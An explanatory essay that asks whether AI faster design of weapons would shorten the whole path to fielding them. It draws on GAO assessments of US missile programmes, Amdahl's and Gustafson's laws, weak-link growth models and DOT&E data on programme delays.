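# Does AI speed up only the design of weapons, or the whole path to fielding them?

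## From an idea to a weapon in service

Weapons acquisition is the process by which a state turns a military need into equipment that its forces can use. Engineering design is one stage, and artificial intelligence (AI) can shorten parts of it. People disagree about how much sooner troops would receive a new weapon if the design stage were shorter, for example if an AI system finished the design of a missile in a week instead of two years.

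The date that matters here is the date of fielding, when units that can use a weapon receive a working version. Production alone is not enough. For example, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) that the Army's programme for augmented-reality headsets produced nearly 10,000 that will go into storage because they do not meet soldiers' needs. Analysts usually measure a programme's length up to its initial capability, the first date at which some units can use the new weapon.

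### The stages

The table divides the route into eight stages and splits each into "thinking work" and "physical work and waiting". Thinking work is analysis, planning, drafting and checking, which a person or a program can do at a computer. Physical work and waiting covers building, shipping, firing and measuring, plus time in queues or fixed waiting periods.

| Stage | Thinking work | Physical work and waiting |
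|---|---|---|
| Stated need | Studying threats, comparing options, writing the requirement | Trials with existing equipment; waiting for commanders and officials to agree |
| Underlying science | Theory, calculation, planning experiments, reading the results | Laboratory work, making new materials, trying components in realistic conditions |
| Contracts and approvals | Drafting tenders and bids, pricing, legal and technical review | Budget cycles, notice periods, legal challenges, queues for a signature |
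| Design | Modelling, drawings, software, trade-offs between range, weight and cost | Wind-tunnel and bench tests that supply numbers the models lack |
| Prototype building | Work instructions, inspection plans, tracing faults | Ordering parts, machining, filling rocket motors, assembly |
| Testing | Test plans, simulation, analysis of the data | Waiting for a range, transport, firings, trials with soldiers |
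| Production | Factory layout, scheduling, quality analysis | Tooling, hiring, making and inspecting each missile |
| Supply and support | Forecasting spares, writing manuals and courses | Shipping, storage, training crews, repairs |

The rows are roughly in order, but contracts and approvals recur throughout the process, and a failed test can send engineers back to the design.

An ordinary example is the missile that the US Army is developing to replace the Stinger, its short-range anti-aircraft missile. The Army wants greater range and lethality than the Stinger has, but none of the new missile's critical technologies is fully mature, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The programme office judged some of them less mature than the contractors had reported. GAO uses a nine-level scale of technology readiness. The bottom two levels require little more than paper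 studies, and level 4 requires components that work together in a laboratory. Level 7, where GAO generally counts a technology as mature, requires a prototype in real operating conditions, such as in an aircraft or a vehicle. According to GAO's earlier work, climbing a single level can take several years and becomes harder near the top. AI might do much of the reading and calculation at the lower levels, but level 7 by definition requires hardware.

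Under current contracts, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin are developing rival prototypes, and the Army plans to choose between them after an operational assessment in the summer of 2027. The programme received less money than it asked for in 2025, so the Army delayed one contractor's technology demonstration by three months. Developmental testing then also started three months late.

Each contractor settled its design approach in early 2025, and the Army plans to start production about three years later, in early 2028. That time goes to building prototypes, firing them, trying the launcher's controls with soldiers and Marines, and picking a winner. GAO reports that testing will use 240 missiles. If AI had cut the design phase to a week, those three years would have started sooner but would not necessarily have been shorter. The contractors are still writing the guidance and control software,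 though, which is intellectual rather than physical work, and a better first design might need fewer test firings to correct.

A Navy missile shows why it is hard to say which stage a delay belongs to. The Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile—Extended Range, an air-launched weapon against enemy air defences, was due to reach initial capability in July 2024, but by the time of GAO's assessment officials expected September 2026. A flight test failed in February 2025 because of a software fault, which the programme blamed on a lack of rigour in the contractor's software development and testing. The delay would be recorded under testing, though much of it could be attributed to poor thinking work of the kind AI might improve.

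The Stinger's replacement has not reached production, so the example for the later stages is another Army weapon, the Precision Strike Missile, a ballistic missile that troops launch from existing rocket launchers. It entered production in July 2025 after 11 flight tests. Failures in the first phase of operational testing then delayed the decision on full-rate production by six months. Programme officials told GAO that they had delivered nearly 100 missiles and planned more than 800 through fiscal year 2030. The Army began giving units early versions in September 2023, well before the official date of initial capability, so the official date can overstate how long troops wait for their first usable missiles.

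Supply and support come last in the table, but they must be ready by the same date as the missile. Initial capability typically means that some units have the system and can operate and maintain it, which requires crews, spare parts and manuals. The Stinger's replacement will work with air defence vehicles the Army already has, so it will need less of this preparation than a missile that required a new launcher.

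### Lead time, throughput and the critical path

Speed can mean either lead time or throughput. Lead time is how long one weapon takes to get from the start of its programme to initial capability. Throughput is how many weapons or programmes a system completes in a given period. One can change without the other. For example, a factory might take two years to build a missile, including the wait for parts, but have enough missiles under way to finish one every day. Adding a second identical line would double throughput, but each missile would still take two years.

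The same distinction applies to design. An AI system that produced ten good missile designs a month would greatly raise the throughput of design offices. But if all ten needed the same test range, the range would become the bottleneck, limiting the output of the whole process, and the average design might wait longer than it does today. A state that wants a new type of missile sooner has to shorten its lead time. If it wants more missiles of an existing type, it has to raise the throughput of its factories, and new designs do little to help with that unless they are easier to make.

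Lead time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Only shortening this chain brings the end date forward. Take an invented programme in which design lasts 24 months, building prototypes 12, testing 18 and producing the first batch 12. That chain is 66 months long. Alongside it a second team needs 50 months to build a launcher and train crews, and both teams start on the same day. Speeding up the launcher gains nothing, because the missile is later anyway. Now let AI cut the design to a week. The missile's chain falls to about 42 months, but the launcher still takes 50, so units get the weapon 16 months sooner, not 24. The launcher has become the critical path, and any further speeding of the missile is wasted until somebody speeds up the launcher too. (Amdahl's law, the formula for how much a whole process speeds up when only a part of it does,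 covers the simpler case of a single chain.)

Faster production of the US Navy's new air and missile defence radars has not put them to sea any sooner, because the destroyers and other ships that will carry them are late. The manufacturer improved its factory, partly with digital tools that trace production errors and model the production line, and now finishes radars faster than ships are ready for them. GAO found that the Navy was storing eight finished radars and part of a ninth, at a cost of $1.6 million a year. Programme officials said that negotiated prices made storage cheaper than slowing production, so storing them may well have been sensible.

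Testing and production can delay each other. When a hypersonic missile shared by the Army and Navy had problems in flight tests, the services stopped producing it until it had passed. The interruptions made it hard for the contractor to keep the same staff in the same jobs from one production run to the next. GAO reports that Navy programme officials now count a shortage of missiles for testing among the main risks to their schedule, so tests may now have to wait for production. Any estimate of the time AI could save has to assign such delays to individual stages, which would be difficult here.

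### How long it takes now

GAO's July 2026 assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapons programmes, in which the department plans to invest over $2.4 trillion. The average time to deliver a capability has risen to more than 12 years.

That figure is the time from the start of a programme to its actual or planned initial capability, so a programme that ran exactly to schedule could still take 12 years. The headline of Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) misreports this duration as a delay, although the article itself quotes GAO's wording correctly. Actual delays vary widely and are usually shorter. The Navy's anti-radiation missile was a little over two years behind its earlier date, and some destroyers are up to 55 months late.

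Nor does the average cover all 104 programmes. It comes from the 75 that count as major defense acquisition programs, a legal category that generally begins at $1 billion of research and development or $4.5 billion of procurement. GAO splits these into three groups:

| Major programmes | Number | Average time from programme start to initial capability |
|---|---|---|
| Already at initial capability | 43 | 132 months (11 years) |
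| Not yet there, with a public date | 17 | 149 months expected (over 12 years) |
| No reported date, or a classified one | 15 | Unknown |

Together the first two groups average about 137 months, or roughly eleven and a half years, so "more than 12 years" fits the unfinished programmes better than the whole set. The difference hardly matters for the argument about AI. The third group matters more because it includes programmes so late that they are working out new dates. GAO also found eight programmes that had delayed intermediate steps, such as operational testing, without reporting a later finish date. It expects the average to keep rising. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (Carson, 2026), a conference summary of GAO's previous edition, put the average at almost 12 years a year earlier. Some of the change between editions comes from differences in which programmes are included.

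For most programmes, the average is measured from the start of full engineering development. The stated need and the early science mostly come before that, so the full wait from first idea to weapon in service is longer than the average. But these programmes are the Pentagon's most expensive purchases, including submarines and aircraft carriers, and a small missile or a drone may take far less time. GAO leaves out classified programmes and the Missile Defense Agency's systems.

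The Pentagon also has a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, in which a programme is supposed to prototype or field something within five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technologies when they entered, and many have struggled to deliver anything units could use. The F-15EX fighter, which entered with mature technologies, reached full-rate production within five years. GAO attributes much of the slowness of acquisition in general to immature technology and to fixing requirements early, then working through the stages in sequence. It also reports that few programmes have a digital twin (a computer model of a particular system, kept up to date with data from the real one) and that most have had trouble with staffing.

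For the question about AI, the most serious gap in the 12-year figure is that GAO does not divide it by stage. Cutting design to one week could save nearly six years if design takes six of the 12, but less than a year if it takes one. Anyone who claims that design is a major or minor part of the delay therefore needs other evidence.

Sceptics argue that testing, production and approvals take most of the time needed to field a weapon, and that faster design would not shorten these steps much. They think a missile designed in a week would enter service only a little sooner.

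The counterargument is that advanced AI would also ease bottlenecks in testing, production, supply and paperwork, so estimates should not assume that only design gets faster. The weaker version of this claim is that bottlenecks would shift to whatever AI helps least, and the stronger version is that they would largely disappear.

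## How to calculate what one faster stage is worth

Speeding up one stage of a process saves more time overall when that stage takes up a larger share of the total. The standard formula for this, Amdahl's law, comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, expected smaller gains than some other engineers did from connecting many processors to share a calculation, because computers have to do part of their work in sequence. He reported that about 40% of the instructions were housekeeping, or data management, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. He thought designers of a special-purpose machine might halve the share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third. Even after such a reduction, housekeeping alone would limit the speedup to between five and seven times. Amdahl concluded that engineers would waste their effort on parallel processing unless they also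 sped up sequential processing by nearly as much.

His article contains no equations, but the formula follows in a few steps. Suppose a process takes time T, and one part of it takes a fraction p of that time. Someone makes this part s times faster and leaves everything else alone. The rest still takes (1 − p)T, and the faster part takes pT/s. The speed-up of the whole is the old time divided by the new time, and T cancels:

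speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p). If housekeeping takes 20% of a computer's time and only the rest is sped up, p is 0.8 and the ceiling is 5, the lower end of Amdahl's range.

### A programme of 144 months

The next table shows a hypothetical programme whose stages run one after another. Its total length matches GAO's average of about 12 years, but the division into stages and the split between thinking work and other work are invented.

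| Stage | Total months | Thinking work | Physical work and waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and approvals | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Design | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Prototype building | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| Testing | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| First production | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| Whole programme | 144 | 78 | 66 |

Design takes 36 of the programme's 144 months, so p is 0.25. If AI makes design ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.75 + 0.025), or 1.29. Design shrinks from 36 months to 3.6, and the programme from 144 months to 111.6. The other results below use the same method.

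| What AI does | Months left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Makes design twice as fast | 126 | 1.14 |
| Makes design ten times as fast | 111.6 | 1.29 |
| Makes design instant | 108 | 1.33 |
| Makes all thinking work ten times as fast | 73.8 | 1.95 |
| Removes all thinking work | 66 | 2.18 |
| Also halves the physical work in prototypes, testing and production | 36 | 4 |

Most of the gain from faster design comes from the first increases in speed. Doubling the speed of design saves 18 months, while going from ten times as fast to instant saves only another 3.6 months. Once an AI system can design a missile in a few months, a later system that can do it in a week or an afternoon would make little difference to this programme.

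The sceptics' case rests on the third row. Even a perfect design tool leaves 108 months of other work, so the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1.33. That would still save three years at most, which could matter a great deal to a state that expects a war. Anyone who uses Amdahl's law in this debate should therefore give the months saved as well as the ratio.

The rejoinder uses the same formula with a larger p, because its supporters count the thinking work in every stage. In the example, that work takes 78 months, or 54% of the programme, which raises the maximum speedup to 2.18 times. Both sides can accept Amdahl's law and still get different answers, because one sets p to design's share of the programme and the other to the share of all the work a computer could do.

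The split favors AI in at least one way, because it counts all 36 months of design as thinking work, although design teams also need wind-tunnel and bench tests. It also assumes that AI can remove 18 of the 24 months that contracts and approvals take. Whether it can depends on how much of that time officials spend reading and writing, and how much the paperwork spends waiting in a queue.

AI would also have to speed up physical work to reach the last row. When several parts get faster, the overall speed-up is 1 divided by the sum of each part's share of the original time over its own speed-up. Removing the thinking work leaves 60 months of building, firing and manufacturing, plus 6 months of waiting for contracts and approvals. Halving the 60 months and leaving the 6 unchanged shortens the programme to 36 months, a quarter of its original length.

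The order in which people count these savings affects how large they look. Halving the physical work saves 30 months whether or not AI has removed the thinking work. The speed-up is 1.26 if the programme would otherwise take 144 months, but 1.83 if AI has already cut it to 66, because 30 months is a larger share of a shorter programme. A faster test range therefore becomes relatively more valuable after AI has shortened design.

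A tenfold speed-up would cut the programme to 14.4 months. For the ceiling 1/(1 − p) to reach 10, p must be at least 0.9, so AI would have to eliminate about 130 of the 144 months. If AI made its part only 20 times faster, that part would have to be nearly 95% of the programme. Even with all the thinking work gone, the 66 months of physical work and waiting would have to go almost five times faster. People who expect weapons to arrive ten times sooner must therefore expect much faster factories and test ranges and much shorter waiting periods, as well as AI that can reason well enough.

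### How many weapons a year

So far the question has been lead time. Throughput follows another rule when every weapon has to pass through the same limited facilities. Suppose a state can complete 10 new designs a year, run 4 test campaigns and start production of 6 new weapons. Each weapon needs one of each, so only 4 a year can get through:

throughput = the smallest of 10, 4 and 6 = 4

If AI raises the number of designs to 100, throughput stays at 4 a year. If the state doubles its test capacity to 8, it starts production of 6 weapons a year, a 50% increase, because production is now the bottleneck. To bring all of the original 10 designs into production each year, it would need two and a half times its present test capacity and two-thirds more production capacity.

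This minimum rule is stricter than Amdahl's law, under which faster design always saves at least a little time in a chain of sequential stages. If the test range is already full, extra design capacity adds no weapons per year.

A stage can also become shorter without gaining capacity. In the 144-month programme, AI could take 12 months of planning and analysis out of the testing stage. If engineers did that work in an office while another missile was using the range, the range could still handle only 4 campaigns a year. Each weapon would arrive a year sooner, but the number arriving each year would not increase. AI would raise capacity only if it also cut the time each missile occupied the range or the number of firings each one needed.

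### Weak links

Economists have studied the same problem in whole industries and economies. Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) models products that lose much of their value if any one task goes wrong. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because cold weather made one of its thousands of kinds of components, the O-rings, malfunction. In the model, each task has a quality between 0 and 1, which is the average share of the product's full value that remains after the task. Leaving aside machinery and the scale of production, the product's expected value is these qualities multiplied together.

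Because the qualities of the stages are multiplied together, a better design adds more value when the other stages are done well. If each of five stages has a quality of 0.95, the finished weapon has 77% of its full value on average, and a perfect design would raise this to 81%. If testing has a quality of only 0.5, the weapon has 41% of its full value, and a perfect design adds only about two points. Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a single chain of production, just as two mediocre chefs cannot do the work of one good one.

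In a variant of the model, workers perform the tasks in order and can catch a mistake before the next stage. Late mistakes then waste more, because they spoil a product that already contains the earlier workers' work, so firms do best by putting their most reliable workers at the end. By analogy, an AI system that makes occasional errors would do less damage in early weapons design, if someone checked the result, than in the inspection of finished missiles.

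Kremer's model concerns mistakes. A broader model concerns how much total output rises when some tasks get much more productive. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use one to estimate how AI might affect economic growth. In simplified form, total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task and on a weight αᵢ for its importance:

Y = (Σ αᵢYᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

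The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. Economists call an essential task that limits total output a weak link.

Amdahl's law and the minimum rule are special cases of this formula. When σ is one half, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ equals −1, and the formula reduces to 1/Y = Σ αᵢ/Yᵢ. If αᵢ is a stage's share of the original time and Yᵢ is how many times faster the stage has become, then αᵢ/Yᵢ is the time the stage now takes as a fraction of the old total, and Y is the speed-up of the whole programme. When only one stage has improved, this is Amdahl's law. When σ is close to zero, the exponent is a very large negative number, so the smallest Yᵢ dominates the sum and Y approaches that value, as in the example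 of the 4 test campaigns.

The formula also gives the benefit of having an unlimited amount of one input. Jones and Tonetti divide all tasks into a group that machines perform with infinite productivity and a group that stays as it was. Because the exponent is negative when σ is below one, the term for the infinitely productive group falls to zero and only the other group's term remains. If the improved tasks originally accounted for a share p of total cost, output rises by a factor of

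(1 / (1 − p))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The next table applies this to the invented programme, measuring each stage in months rather than money. In a real programme, design's share of the money could differ a lot from its share of the time.

| Elasticity σ | Unlimited design (p = 0.25) | Unlimited thinking work (p = 0.54) |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.18 |
| 0.8 | 3.16 | 22.7 |
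| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The value of σ matters at least as much as the share. Calculating the lead time of a fixed chain doesn't require estimating σ, because adding up the months is the same as setting σ to one half. A higher value means that plenty of one kind of work can partly replace another. If engineers could run a million simulated flights and so needed fewer real ones, design and analysis would replace some testing, and Amdahl's ceiling of 1.33 would be too low. σ is near zero if a test range can host only 4 campaigns a year no matter what else improves.

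Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, names three things that determine what AI can do for any field of research: the share of tasks that AI performs (p), its productivity at those tasks (s) and the strength of the bottlenecks (σ). Much of the public argument about AI and weapons concerns s, such as whether design takes a week or a day. In the examples above, however, s makes the least difference of the three once it passes about ten.

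### What the growth model shows

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ. They take it from research on how easily firms can replace workers with machines, where most estimates are below one. The preferred estimate in one survey of that research is 0.3, and newer estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ for individual tasks should be no higher than these broader estimates, which also include the effect of firms automating additional tasks.

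They also point to spending on computers. As computing power became far cheaper, computers' share of income in US private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share on it as its price fell. Similarly, in the 144-month programme, making design ten times faster cuts its share of the total time from 25% to about 3%, so speeding up design further is worth very little.

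This evidence gives a reason to doubt that σ is above one, but it comes from the economy as a whole and doesn't establish what σ is for missile design and testing.

With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in even a large share of work raises output only modestly. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, and unlimited software would raise total output by only about 1%. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI performs half of all paid labour, a third of the economy, with infinite productivity. They report a gain of 18%, though their formula gives almost 19%. Even if AI did 95% of all tasks with infinite productivity, output would rise to only about 3.6 times today's level. With σ at 0.5, as in Amdahl's law, it would rise to 20 times today's level.

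These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. In the second half of the paper, the set grows because automation produces more ideas, which improve machines, which then take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti run this model forward under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. If AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, growth rises only from about 2% a year now to 2.5% in 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

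Once income becomes infinite, the model no longer describes anything real, but the time it takes to get there is informative. Even on very favourable assumptions, the last weak links delay the explosion for decades. In the slower case, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines eventually perform every task or people must always do 3% of them. For weapons, the weak and strong forms of the rejoinder might also look alike for a long time, because fielding would speed up gradually in both until the last bottlenecks disappeared.

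The paper's historical half supports the rejoinder more. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, but had kept improving them at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the growth in private business productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. Most of the benefit came from spreading machines to more tasks. By analogy, if AI can do useful work in testing and contracts, a defence ministry would gain more from extending fairly good AI to those stages than from buying a better AI for design.

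Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that their numbers are uncertain. To measure how many tasks firms had automated in each decade, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which they call a "heroic measurement". When they halve the resulting rate of automation, one of their central estimates for private business, the minimum amount by which machines improve faster than people, falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their estimate of the income gain by 2060 also fell from 19% in the January draft to 13% in March. In slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) puts the gain at 15% and raises growth in the fast case to 13%, from just under 10% in the March paper. The slowing effect of weak links is a more reliable result than any of the dates.

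Estimating how long physical tasks will remain weak links is even harder. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025), a short theoretical note, gives an example in which replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. If the world's computing power grows by about 22% a year, AI takes over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. If computing power doubled every year instead, it would take about 3 years and 27 years. The inputs are rough guesses, and the delay depends heavily on them. The example is useful mainly for illustrating a period in which AI has taken over most of the cognitive work but most of the physical work remains.

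### Where the assumptions fail

Amdahl's law is arithmetic, but its results depend on the assumptions people make when they use it. The 1.33 ceiling on the overall speedup from faster design holds only if the other 108 months stay the same, and several things could change them.

Getting a design right the first time also saves time in later stages, because it avoids rework after failed tests. Suppose a 144-month programme includes 36 months of design and redesign, and two test failures that each add 4 months of prototype building and 8 months of testing. If AI made design instant and also prevented both failures, the programme would save the 36 months of design and another 24 months of rebuilding and retesting. It would take 84 months, a speed-up of 1.71. Applying Amdahl's law to the design stage alone would miss 24 of the 60 months saved.

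Rework can also cancel the time saved. If engineers trusted a fast but error-prone design tool and had one extra test failure as a result, the programme would take 120 months instead of 108, even with instant redesign. Three extra failures would cancel the entire saving. In the invented programme, as with the Navy missile's software fault, mistakes made at a desk lengthen the physical stages. AI's effect on the number of failed tests matters more than how quickly it produces a design.

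Amdahl's law also treats each stage's share of the time as fixed, although people can move between stages. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, updates Kremer's model by giving each worker a fixed amount of time to divide among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. In the invented programme, engineers whom AI frees from design might help prepare tests and cut the testing stage from 36 months to 27. With instant design as well, the programme would take 99 months, a speed-up of 1.45. This would work only if the testing stage was short of engineers, because extra designers cannot make a rocket motor cure faster or free a test range that another programme has booked.

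The way thinking work and physical work alternate may favour the sceptics. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find that AI tends to perform the steps of a job in unbroken runs, and that people use it less in jobs where the steps suited to AI are scattered. Design in the 144-month programme is one long run of thinking work, but the other 42 months of thinking work are split up by deliveries, firings and signatures, so AI might remove less of that work than the table suggests. However, the evidence concerns ordinary jobs, and officials could reorganise the work to suit AI. They might also overlap or skip stages, which would change the sequence on which all these sums are based.

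Finally, a calculation in months doesn't measure improvements in the weapon itself. A state that can test only 4 designs a year is more likely to find very good ones if it can choose from 100 designs instead of 10, as long as engineers can tell which are best before testing. They might also choose designs that are easier to manufacture, in which case the benefit would come in the production stage.

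Computer scientists had a similar argument about whether to hold the job fixed. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) described three scientific programs that his laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories, ran on a 1,024-processor machine. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence, so Amdahl's law would allow speed-ups of only about 110 to 200. Gustafson reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

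The difference comes from what he measured. Amdahl's law assumes that people run the same problem on a faster machine. Gustafson pointed out that scientists usually run a bigger problem in about the same time, for instance by dividing the object they are simulating into a finer grid. The part of the work that processors can share grows with the problem, but the sequential part hardly grows at all. He therefore asked how long a single processor would have needed for the bigger job. If p is now the improved part's share of the time on the faster system, the answer is

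scaled speed-up = (1 − p) + ps

In the invented programme, this means engineers keep their 36 months of design and use AI to do ten times as much work in them. They might compare hundreds of airframes or study thousands of possible failures. By Gustafson's measure, the programme does 0.75 + 2.5, or 3.25 times as much work, but the troops still wait 144 months. His reply is a good reason to expect better weapons from faster design, but not earlier fielding, unless the extra design work saves time later, for example by preventing failed tests. It also assumes that the other stages stay the same size. A more ambitious missile may need more test firings, which would delay its fielding.

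Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes the economists' version of the argument. He accepts the model in the January draft of Jones and Tonetti as a way to measure past automation but doubts that it can predict the effects of AI. He objects that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas people have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding everything else up. He also objects that the model has no separate place for AI that improves AI, and that Jones and Tonetti estimate its key numbers from decades when AI could do far less than it can now.

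Two of Coey's other suggestions bear directly on the table of 78 and 66 months. He proposes adding "digital workers" to the model, a stock of AI labour that grows with investment instead of with the population. A weapons programme would then have enough analysts, planners and people to draft documents at every stage, which is close to removing all the thinking work. He also suggests that people and machines may perform a bottleneck task together. A technician building a prototype might finish sooner if an AI system helped trace faults, even though the job would still be physical, so some of the 66 months could shrink without any robots.

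Coey offers these as directions for new models and admits that suggesting them is far easier than building them. The faster of the two cases in the March paper partly answers his complaint about relying on the past, but even there growth takes decades to explode. His point about directing effort at bottlenecks is the strongest objection to a simple use of Amdahl's law, because using a fixed p means assuming that nobody responds when design gets faster and testing becomes the bottleneck. How strongly people respond depends on who can act. A company that owns its whole production line can move money to the slowest stage, but a missile contractor waiting for a government test range or an official's signature may know what the bottleneck is and be unable to fix it.

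## The case that design is not what takes the time

A defence ministry that expects AI to expose a bottleneck can start widening it in advance. Lavelle (2025), in *Steel, Sweat, and Silicon*, urges the Pentagon to do so. He is a US Navy engineering officer who founded a software development team, and the Modern War Institute at West Point published his essay in January 2025. His argument runs as follows:

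1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can do at a computer, may be only years away.
2. Weapons come out of a cycle. Observations from the battlefield suggest an idea, researchers prove the science, engineers design and build a prototype, testers try it, and factories make it in quantity.
3. Today, skilled human intelligence is the hardest input to find at every step of the cycle.
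4. AGI would make intelligence abundant, so other inputs would become the scarce ones.
5. AGI could draft plans and run simulations very quickly, but it could not assemble parts or measure real conditions by itself, and general-purpose robots are still clumsy.
6. Laboratories, factories, test ranges and networks for collecting combat data would therefore limit how fast a state gets new weapons.

This case depends mostly on the claim about physical work. An AI system might propose a new material, but a laboratory still has to make and test it. The US Navy's rail gun, which fired projectiles with electricity instead of explosives, ran into physical obstacles. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, the Navy spent about $500 million on it over 15 years and cancelled it in 2021. Heat wore out the barrels, the gun fired slowly, and ships could not supply enough power. Better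 calculations might have exposed those limits sooner, which would have saved money but not produced a usable gun.

Lavelle also wants faster reports from the field. His example is the P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter. Its early pilots complained about its range and performance at altitude, so engineers fitted a different engine. An AI system that never received such complaints would be solving the wrong problem. He recommends satellite links for every military platform, more test sites, factories that can switch quickly between designs, and steady orders for cheap, short-lived weapons.

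He expects the whole cycle, including fielding, to speed up, and writes that the tempo of military innovation could shift from decades to weeks. He argues that physical capacity will decide who benefits. But he gives no figures for how long any stage takes, so the essay doesn't show how much of the wait is due to design.

### Design's share of the schedule

None of the studies below isolates design. Comparing programmes that started at different points comes closest to separating the stages. A large US programme normally begins officially at Milestone B, when officials approve full engineering development. A few with mature technology skip that phase and begin at Milestone C, the decision to start production.

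*Recent Improvements in Acquisition Speed to Initial Operational Capability* (Antón, 2026) examined 128 major programmes that had reached initial capability. The 17 that began at Milestone C took 3.5 years on average. The 111 that began at Milestone B took about 8.2 years on average when the paper's older and newer groups are combined. The gap of 4.7 years is roughly what development adds, and development includes building and testing prototypes as well as designing.

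If design accounted for half of that gap, which is only a guess, it would take about 29% of the 8.2 years. By Amdahl's law, even instant design would then make fielding at most 1.4 times as fast. Removing all of development would make it 2.3 times as fast and still leave three and a half years. These numbers support the sceptics' case, but the two groups contain different weapons, and programmes that can skip development may be easier in other ways too.

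The milestones are also poor markers of when design starts and ends. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an air power think tank, found that significant development work often continues during early production, after Milestone C. Contractors also do some design before Milestone B, while they are maturing the technology, and Antón's measurements leave out that time.

His averages are well below GAO's 12 years, partly because he includes old programmes and leaves out unfinished ones. Leaving out unfinished programmes also makes recent ones look faster. Programmes that began at Milestone B since 2010 averaged 5.6 years, against 8.7 for earlier ones, but his data do not yet include any programme that began in 2018 and will take 12 years.

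Testing looks less important in budgets than in schedules. Steckler's paper on military adoption of AI cites a report by RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, which put testing at 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. But even a cheap test can delay a programme for months while engineers wait for a test range.

History offers the sceptics some indirect support. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that also works for the Pentagon, measured how long programmes since 1980 took to get from Milestone B to initial capability. Van Atta, Kneece and colleagues (2015) report in *Assessing Weapon System Acquisition Cycle Times* that the average had not grown, contrary to common belief. Engineers' design software improved enormously over those decades, so one might have expected a clear fall, but the weapons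 changed too. Tate (2016) argued in *Acquisition Cycle Time*, a set of IDA slides, that a programme's content determines its schedule in much the same way as its cost. Better tools may have led officials to ask for more ambitious weapons, much as Gustafson's scientists ran bigger problems on faster machines.

Drezner and Smith's 1990 RAND study, *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules*, found that the time to design and develop weapons had apparently lengthened, and that no single, narrow policy change would shorten the cycle. Several changes would have to work together, as one would expect from Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model. This suggests that there are several bottlenecks.

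### Design faults that appear in testing

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, disputes the claim, often made by sceptics, that testing is the real bottleneck. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) covers 115 programmes that ran at least six months late and had a full-rate production decision after 2000. Most were late for more than one reason, so the percentages for each reason add up to far more than 100.

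| Reason for delay | Programmes | Share of the 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance problem that testers discovered | 87 | 76% |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software, integration or quality control | 61 | 53% |
| Trouble running the tests, such as missing targets or ships | 26 | 23% |

DOT&E concludes that tests rarely cause delay by themselves. Much more often, a test reveals a fault that engineers have to fix before the programme can continue. All 26 programmes that had trouble running their tests also had at least one other problem. The office oversees operational testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the counts support it.

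The 87 programmes matter most for the argument about AI. A schedule would probably record the delay after a failed test as testing, as with the Navy missile's software fault, even though diagnosis and redesign are thinking work. Counting only the original design phase therefore understates how much design work a programme contains.

Van Atta and his co-authors suggest that many of the performance problems came from choosing a technical approach that engineers could not make work within the planned time and budget. They call this a reasonable but unconfirmed hypothesis. If it is right, part of the time that sceptics attribute to testing is due to poor early decisions, and an AI system that helped engineers make better ones could save that time.

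The same evidence is also a reason not to pursue speed for its own sake. The contract for the US Army's THAAD missile defence system was awarded in 1992 and tests began in 1995, but troops did not receive the first system until 2008. After years of failed tests, its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and quality control were to blame.

DOT&E's counts have limits that affect both sides of the argument. They cover the reasons programmes ran late but not how long each stage lasted, so they would leave out a programme that planned five years of testing and kept to its plan. They also count a one-year delay the same as a ten-year delay. A late decision does not always mean late weapons, either. The Reaper drone's full-rate production decision slipped by more than seven years without affecting deliveries of the aircraft.

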